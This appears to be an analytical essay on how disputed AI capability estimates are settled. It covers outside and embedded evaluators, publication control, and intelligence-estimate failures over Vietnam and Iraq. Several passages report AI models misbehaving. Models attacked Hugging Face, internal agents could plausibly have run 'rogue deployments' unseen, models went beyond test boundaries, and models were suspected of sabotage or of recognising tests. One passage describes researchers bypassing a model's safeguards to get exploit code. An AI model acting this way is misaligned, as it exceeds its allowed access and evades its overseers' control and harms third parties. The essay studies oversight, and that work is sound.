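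The EU has gone furthest towards giving this judgement to an outside body. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. But developers don't need its permission to release a model, so if estimates conflict on launch day, the model can go on sale while the Office investigates. A drug company needs its regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, so delay hurts the company and gives it a reason to hand over evidence quickly.

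The code of practice that accompanies the Act also asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues suggest that querying the model might be enough for a minor update. They would consider full access, including the model's internal workings and the ability to retrain it, when a release decision depends on the result, as it would if an outside body had to choose between two capability estimates.

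American state laws mostly add disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers don't have to use outside evaluators, though. Lawmakers in Illinois have gone further by backing compulsory outside audits. But an audit might check only whether a company follows its own framework, and a company could do that and still get the capability estimate wrong.

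The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Reuters notes that the one-page text leaves open how to conduct these evaluations. The accord is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding". It may still have had an effect, since OpenAI cited it in November when announcing its own programme for outside assessors.

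### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Even the power to block releases would have come too late. An embedded evaluator works inside the company while it trains and uses the model, and can therefore also examine the company's monitoring and procedures.

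Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on September 12 to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators observe models during training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

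OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately assess its monitoring |
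| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception |

All four tasks concern alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) or the safeguards around the model. None of the groups has the job of deciding how capable a model is, so this first phase would do little to settle a dispute like the one in the invented case.

The terms vary a good deal. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo will receive relevant code, datasets and training results. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.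 OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest others.

Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised, which was "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) draws attention to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI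 over copyright.)

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. One of its staff described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the access either with what most outside evaluators had before, which was shallower, or with what an employee has, which is deeper. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts both points. He praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. The limits may also affect what the assessors can conclude. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Nightingale's researchers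 thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

### Who controls publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

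By October 8 Anthropic's position had apparently softened. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

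Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but they can overlap with the evidence readers need. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model is dangerous because of what it did when researchers used an unpublished training method. If the developer redacts the method, the evaluator can publish the conclusion but can't show why anyone should believe it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its principles for outside assessments, also asks for time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but if the dispute is over whether to release the model, the findings could come out after the launch.

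Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that it can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In the invented case, an employee might tell an evaluator that her team had known for weeks that its harness was losing passwords. The evaluator would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence from the transcripts before reporting this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could at least disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they often can't tell from a redacted report.

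METR has acknowledged limits on its independence. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. METR says both sides understood informally that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". If OpenAI had blocked an unfavourable conclusion, the public might never have known that METR had reached it.

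METR obtained better terms for a larger exercise in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. The companies could redact their own non-public information from METR's report but had no right to approve it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against efforts to detect and stop them.

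The companies could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of that information. METR doesn't report that any did, but because they could, readers can infer less from a reassuring result. If ten companies joined and the two with the worst findings left, the report would cover eight fairly safe companies and nobody outside would know about the other two.

METR admits that its judgement was affected by its need for good relationships with the companies. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each participant received a private report, so the public version gives readers little help in finding where METR and a particular developer disagreed.

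### When reviewers disagreed with Anthropic

METR's reviews of individual Anthropic reports are much more useful for that purpose. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It agreed with the conclusion but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and thought there might be more.

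Anthropic revised its report during the review. METR published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions and told readers to rely on the first. This is a good way to handle corrections because outsiders can see what the developer claimed before and after criticism.

In its May review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR identified five important claims and agreed with four. The fifth was that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR was uncertain about this claim because partial automation might also be dangerous. It also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields.

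The immediate results were modest. Apart from the expected correction about the staff survey, METR mainly recommended new measures, such as tracking how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used computing power. But the later dispute over the research threshold ended in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement came days after METR's independent assessment, which suggests that METR's work may have contributed, although Anthropic gave other reasons.

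If METR had been able to block Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic might have made a far better case than a survey of 16 employees. METR wrote that, without the evidence that accumulated after release, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have classed some problems as critical. But the power to block might also have delayed a model that METR later judged to pose very little risk. Anyone who wants an outside body to decide has to accept some delays of this kind.

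### Knowledge, money and shared mistakes

A developer's staff may have worked with a model for months before an outsider sees it, so they may understand it better. Outsiders can still find serious weaknesses in the developer's reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people, each working about one day a week for three months, examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. One premise was that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers responded with examples of ordinary accidents that did great damage without any stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes.

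But the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, and they couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They could see a flaw in the argument but didn't know how dangerous it was. More access would fix much of this. Outsiders know too little partly because the developer is in control, so their ignorance is a weak reason to keep it in control.

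A more serious problem is that a developer that pays its evaluator can hire a more agreeable one next time. Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy for this problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI evaluations are harder to recheck than chimney emissions, but a central fund and random assignment would be easy enough to copy.

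Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed stricter conditions in a public letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They want evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the first condition, because it formed a large partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers.

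METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. It also depends on developers for access. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they wrote the report. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure more than a change in funding.

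Outside evaluators can also be wrong, and several may make the same mistake, because a few groups do much of the evaluation and often use similar methods. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If several evaluators used the same model to read transcripts, they might all overlook the same evidence. Outsiders have made practical mistakes too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of a test at two outside testing partners.

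An outside body with the power to block a release would have its own incentives. The public would blame it for approving a model that criminals then used in an attack, but few people would notice the benefits lost to a needless delay. Suppose it counted the full harm of a missed danger but only a tenth of the harm of needless safeguards. If a missed danger is again three times as harmful as needless safeguards, the body would demand safeguards at any probability above about 3%. The right threshold was 25%, and the developer in the earlier calculation would have waited until 77%. A law could limit both distortions by fixing the threshold in advance and leaving the body to judge only the probability.

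The body would still have to decide how to reach that probability. If three evaluators gave it estimates of 5%, 20% and 60%, it would face the same choice as the chief executive. Its main advantages would be that it could order the developer to hand over transcripts and would have no launch date to meet.

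## How decisions taken on a disputed estimate go wrong

People can adopt any of the five approaches and still decide badly. They may bargain to a middle figure, change what they are counting, lose a dissent while summarising, choose the estimate that suits an existing plan, or settle the question because of a deadline. All five failures occurred between two American intelligence disputes, one over enemy numbers in Vietnam in 1967 and the other over Iraq's weapons in 2002. Some have also occurred in decisions about AI models, although a faulty procedure doesn't always lead to harm.

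### Bargaining to a middle figure

Suppose the developer in the invented case honestly puts the model's success rate at 10%, the outside evaluator puts it at 60%, and both expect to split the difference, which gives 35%. If the developer opens at 0% instead, the result falls to 30%, and the evaluator has a reason to open at 80%. The final figure then depends on who exaggerates more. A pooling formula also gives a figure between the extremes, but it works best on estimates that the evaluators gave separately, before anyone could bargain. The usual warning sign of bargaining is a figure that changes without new evidence.

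In 1967, American commanders in Vietnam were fighting a war of attrition. According to Charlie Company's *Order of Battle*, General William Westmoreland, who led Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), sought a "crossover point", when his forces would eliminate enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. The enemy's total strength affected how close victory seemed. At a net loss of 5,000 a month, a force of 292,000 would last just under five years and a force of 500,000 more than eight.

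In May 1967 the US military command in Vietnam (MACV) counted 292,000 enemy forces, while the CIA thought there were probably about 500,000. Much of the gap came from irregulars (part-time guerrillas and village militias). MACV estimated that there were 100,000 to 120,000 of them, but the CIA had documents suggesting that there were already 250,000 to 300,000 by the end of 1965. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had been arguing for higher figures since the summer of 1966.

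The two sides met in Honolulu in February and seemed close to agreement afterwards. In May, MACV's own intelligence staff produced much higher estimates of the irregulars. But MACV's intelligence chief then left Vietnam, and his successor resisted a higher total. The two sides met again at CIA headquarters in August and in Saigon in September.

The command was worried about publicity. On August 20 Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled that counting the militias would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. MACV had been giving reporters a figure of about 299,000, and Abrams expected them to draw a gloomy conclusion however carefully anyone explained the change. On September 10 George Carver, who led the CIA's team in Saigon, reported the "inescapable conclusion" that Westmoreland had in effect ordered that the total not exceed 300,000.

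A few days later Carver accepted the military's numbers, on the understanding that the estimate would give no figure for the militias. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that Adams called this "rug bazaar bargaining" over facts. When the agencies met again in Washington to finish the estimate, the military lowered its numbers further for no obvious reason. In *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history the CIA published, Ford calls the outcome "a rout" of the agency's efforts.

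The final estimate, approved in November, put the enemy's military strength at 223,000 to 248,000, far below 396,000, the midpoint between the two totals. The CIA had accepted some paragraphs about the militias in place of a number, although a number is much easier to repeat at a press conference.

According to an internal CIA account, Adams had many chances to make his case, but his colleagues and superiors thought it needed considerably more research before anyone could decisively challenge MACV. That may be true, and it is a better excuse for the agency, but doubts about a high figure justify giving a wide range, or both figures with the reasons for each, rather than agreeing on a low one. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, could have presented two totals side by side, as Dulles had done with Soviet missiles in 1960. This would have exposed a quarrel with the military, but it would also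 have removed the need to bargain.

### Changing what is counted

The total fell mainly because the agencies changed what it included:

| Category | MACV, May 1967 | Final estimate, November 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular and supply troops | about 140,000 | 153,000–158,000 |
| Guerrillas | about 113,000, including militias | 70,000–90,000 |
| Village militias | counted with guerrillas | no figure |
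| Political organisers | about 39,000 | 75,000–85,000, outside the total |
| Total | 292,000 | 223,000–248,000 |

War on the Rocks gives the final total as 208,000, which matches the top of the range for regular troops and guerrillas, excluding supply troops. The total fell even though the agencies had raised their figures for troops and for political organisers.

MACV's officers argued for leaving out the militias because their members were often old people, women and teenagers with few weapons. The CIA's analysts replied that these people laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed and wounded American soldiers. Leaving them out also raised a problem of consistency, because if a command excludes militia members from the enemy's total but counts them among the enemy dead, the crossover point will look closer than it is. An honest change of definition would apply to both figures and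 to earlier totals. It is a bad sign when a new definition appears only after someone has seen an unwelcome number.

Historians still disagree about the military's motives. Edwin Moïse, who has written a book on the dispute, thinks MACV deliberately held its figures down. Military intelligence officers later said their superiors had pressured them into compiling estimates they didn't believe. James Wirtz, a political scientist, attributes the dispute to different definitions of an enemy combatant. He also suggested that the Tet Offensive, the wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam that began in January 1968, was a sign that MACV's figures for combat forces had been too high, a suggestion Moïse calls preposterous.

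People also disagree about who was deceived. A 1982 CBS documentary let viewers believe that President Johnson had not known of the higher figures. Westmoreland sued the network, and they settled in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict. Moïse thinks CBS was right about the distortion but wrong about Johnson, who seems to have known a good deal. He also points out that Tet was an American military victory, so the offensive didn't simply prove the pessimists right.

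Reconciliation would have helped here, even if it had only meant writing down exactly what each side claimed. The militias would then have been listed on their own line, and the agencies could have agreed about troops while arguing openly about militias.

A developer can do something similar by changing what triggers a safeguard. Critics accused OpenAI of this in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex with a precautionary High rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seemed to require extra safeguards for internal use of a High-rated model, in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged their research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. If it did, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires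 large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It judged from substitute tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

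OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a model that can hack but loses track of its task after an hour is much less dangerous inside a company than one that can keep going for days. But OpenAI used a different burden of proof for each half of the rule. It rated the model High because it could not rule out the hacking ability, then left out the extra safeguards because it had no evidence of the autonomy, even though it admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy.

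Some evidence in the same system card pointed the other way. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on practice networks suggested improved long-horizon autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. A long hacking session isn't the same as weeks of unsupervised work, so this evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong, but it does make the ability hard to rule out.

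Nobody has publicly linked GPT-5.3-Codex to the kind of harm these safeguards address, so on present evidence only the procedure was faulty. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be good enough for a formal report on its safeguards.

The question of autonomy came up again in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model attacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the attack clearly showed long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. He also thought the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, but acknowledged that the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which left OpenAI room to disagree. OpenAI did not say whether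 it thought the models had reached that level.

Harm followed this time, but it came from later models, and nobody has shown that the safeguards disputed in February would have prevented it. California sued OpenAI in November over the attack, alleging that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

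If OpenAI had acted on the highest credible estimate of autonomy, as it did for hacking, it would probably have added the safeguards in February. An outside body with the authority to interpret the framework could also have settled the question before launch, and such disputes are likely to recur without one. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that the Midas Project made a further complaint in September, saying OpenAI had not published the risk levels that another of its frameworks requires, including one for loss of control. OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and it denies breaking the law.

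### Losing a dissent in the summary

A dissent is easy to cut when someone shortens a report. If editors have an 80% chance of keeping it each time, it has about a 51% chance of remaining after three rounds of shortening (0.8³).

In early 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong. The New York Times reported that the tubes' very hard alloy made them potentially suitable as rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for that purpose. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick. The tubes also matched those Iraq already used in artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department.

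The two departments dissented to different extents. The Department of Energy's intelligence office still agreed that Iraq was trying to revive its nuclear programme, according to the archive that holds the department's *Iraq: Recent Aluminum Tube Procurement Efforts* (2002). Only the State Department's bureau challenged the nuclear case as a whole. A reader who only counted agencies would have found one against the rest, and might have missed that the best-qualified experts had rejected the most concrete piece of evidence.

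The agencies finished a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons on October 1, 2002. Its opening summary, reproduced in FAS's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. The same passage directed readers to the State Department's alternative view at the end of the summary, but the detailed objections on the tubes came about 60 pages later.

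Most people saw less than that. In a public version released the same week, the CIA wrote that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges but that "some" disagreed. The public version did not name the Energy Department, so readers could not tell that "some" included the centrifuge experts. The text released in July 2003 does name the department. The Parliament of Australia's *A Comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* sets the two texts side by side.

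The State Department's bureau also doubted reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. According to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, some later papers omitted this dissent, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 declaration of its weapons programmes. The CIA's director, George Tenet, had already told Congress and the White House that the reports were doubtful.

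Members of Congress could read the full classified estimate before they voted on October 10 and 11 to authorise the use of force. Congressional aides later told the Washington Post that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary.

Someone can easily check for this failure by listing the dissenters named in the full report and seeing which of them still appear in the version that the decision-maker will read. Rival estimates can help a chief executive only if they reach that version, so each dissenter should approve the sentence that describes their view in every shorter version. Caveats can be lost in the same way, as one was in Sam Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex, although that mistake exaggerated the danger and did no obvious harm.

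### Choosing the estimate that fits the plan

President Bush was told about the dissent. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) describes a one-page summary of the estimate that he received in early October 2002. According to the summary, as quoted by Mother Jones, Energy and State Department analysts believed the tubes "more likely are intended for conventional weapons". In his State of the Union address the following January, Bush told Congress that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "suitable for nuclear weapons production" and didn't mention the disagreement.

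Putting both views before the decision-maker therefore wasn't enough. Bush had some grounds for his choice, since most agencies took the centrifuge view and even the Energy Department thought the nuclear programme was active. But he was already preparing for a possible war, and he gave the public only the estimate that supported it. Similarly, the generals who wanted more B-52s during the bomber gap had favoured high estimates of the Soviet bomber fleet. People can often spot this failure by comparing a leader's public statements with the estimate behind them. If the statements are more certain, the leader may have stopped weighing the evidence.

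In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, an outside body whose inspectors had returned to Iraq, correctly told the UN Security Council that the tubes appeared to be for rockets. It had no power to stop a war, and the invasion began on March 20. Pooling the estimates might have helped a little if the centrifuge experts had been given extra weight, but a leader can ignore a pooled figure too. Acting on the highest estimate would have made things worse unless someone had first checked its credibility. The obvious check was to compare the tubes with Iraq's existing rockets. As a precaution, a war is also extremely expensive and cannot be reversed.

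After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. It also found that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were meant for rockets. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the Army's own rocket specialists had wrongly advised that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets. Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements.

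Those inquiries concentrated on the analysts. In 2008 the Senate committee, by then divided largely along party lines, found that US leaders' statements about an Iraqi nuclear programme generally matched the agencies' estimates but did not convey the substantial disagreements behind them. If Bush had described those disagreements, Congress and the public would have had better evidence to judge by, though nobody can show that this would have prevented the war.

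There is no comparably detailed record of an AI executive choosing a convenient capability estimate. That isn't very reassuring, because outsiders rarely see the estimates an executive rejects.

### Letting a deadline decide

The agencies also wrote the Iraq estimate in a hurry. Senators asked for it in September 2002, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks. Such estimates often take months, and several analysts who worked on this one later told the Senate committee that the pace was unusually fast. When time runs out, people tend to fall back on what they already believed or planned. The agencies already assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, and an AI developer is likely to fall back on its planned launch.

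In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testing had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one of them called this "reckless". OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

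Automated testing can save a lot of time, but some abilities only become apparent after people have experimented with a model for a while. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. If testers take two months on average to discover a hidden ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day until they do, they have about a 95% chance of finding it in six months and an 11% chance in a week.

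No public evidence links these short tests to later harm, so this too is at most a fault of procedure. The reports don't describe any dispute over a particular estimate either, but that may be part of the problem, since outside evaluators who have only a few days may never produce an estimate that conflicts with the developer's. METR said it tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in a relatively short time before their release that April, and that it expected more elicitation to improve the results.

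The clearest early sign that a decision will go wrong is a launch date that the company chose before anyone had planned the tests. A cautious default can solve this problem. If an unfinished test counts as a failure to rule out the capability, people who want a quick launch have a reason to start testing earlier. Reconciling the estimates can't solve it, because that also takes time.

Haste can also produce restrictions that prove unnecessary. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted security partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, with immediate effect. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access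 to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The dispute was therefore partly about the safeguards and partly about what the model could do once they were bypassed. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not unlocked any ability unique to Mythos.

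Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not publicly explained its reasoning in similar detail. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

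No attack using the bypass is publicly known. The known harm came from the suspension, which left Fable's users without the model for more than two weeks. A short pause was reasonable while nobody knew how serious the bypass was, but trying the same prompts on weaker models is one of the quickest checks an investigator can make. Anthropic points out that the industry has no agreed scale for the severity of such bypasses, so governments have no standard for when to act. It proposes scoring them partly on how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. An outside body with no product to launch made the decision about Fable, and as far as the public record shows, it acted before anyone had established how much this bypass added to existing tools.

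## What intelligence work can and cannot teach about estimating a model

Intelligence agencies have spent decades estimating the strength of forces they couldn't inspect, and they train analysts in standard methods for doing so. The United States made some of these methods mandatory in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq. An AI developer could easily borrow them, but a method adopted after one failure won't necessarily prevent the next. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that influential insiders shaped these practices without testing them, and that some may make analysis worse.

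### How accurate analysts are

Few agencies could answer the criticism with data. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track how often their forecasts come true.

A Canadian government unit is an exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts there made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a number, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain", but they left the numbers out of the finished reports. Two experts from outside the unit later worked out what had happened.

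The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. A common way to score forecasts is to average the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The analysts scored 0.074. Giving the overall rate at which the events happened as every forecast would have scored 0.24.

Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about a fifth of the numbered forecasts because the outcomes were unclear, and they couldn't score forecasts that used words like "could" or "might" without a number. When they added either group back under cautious assumptions, the score rose only to 0.090 or 0.097.

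The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of it by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. This cut the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, so it would probably help less with new ones. They advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it, and AI evaluators should be at least as careful.

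Mandel and Barnes (2017) studied a larger set of forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, could score 2,013 of them, and again found very good accuracy and some underconfidence. This is reassuring, but it isn't an independent replication because the same two researchers did both studies.

Neither study had a comparison group working without intelligence methods, so neither shows that those methods made the analysts accurate. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and some choices were fairly safe, such as a forecast that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. Estimating a model's capabilities is also more like estimating a hidden quantity, such as how many missiles a country has, than like forecasting an event.

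Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability helped, since the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers. The evidence for training and teamwork is somewhat better. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, report on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. People did better if they were trained in probabilistic reasoning or worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons.

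### Tests of a standard method

The analysis of competing hypotheses is one of the best-known intelligence methods. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it is supposed to be the most likely.

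This rule can mislead analysts because it ignores supporting evidence. In the invented case, suppose an investigator is considering whether the notes file or leaked passwords better explain the outside evaluator's six successes. Four pieces of evidence strongly support the notes file and one strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. The first four have no bearing on leaked passwords, and the fifth mildly contradicts them, for a score of −1. The method then ranks leaked passwords as more likely, even though no evidence supports that explanation.

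*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the method on 50 British analysts. The researchers randomly chose half to learn and use it, while the rest worked however they liked. Each analyst estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes, given the tribes' sizes and 12 facts about him.

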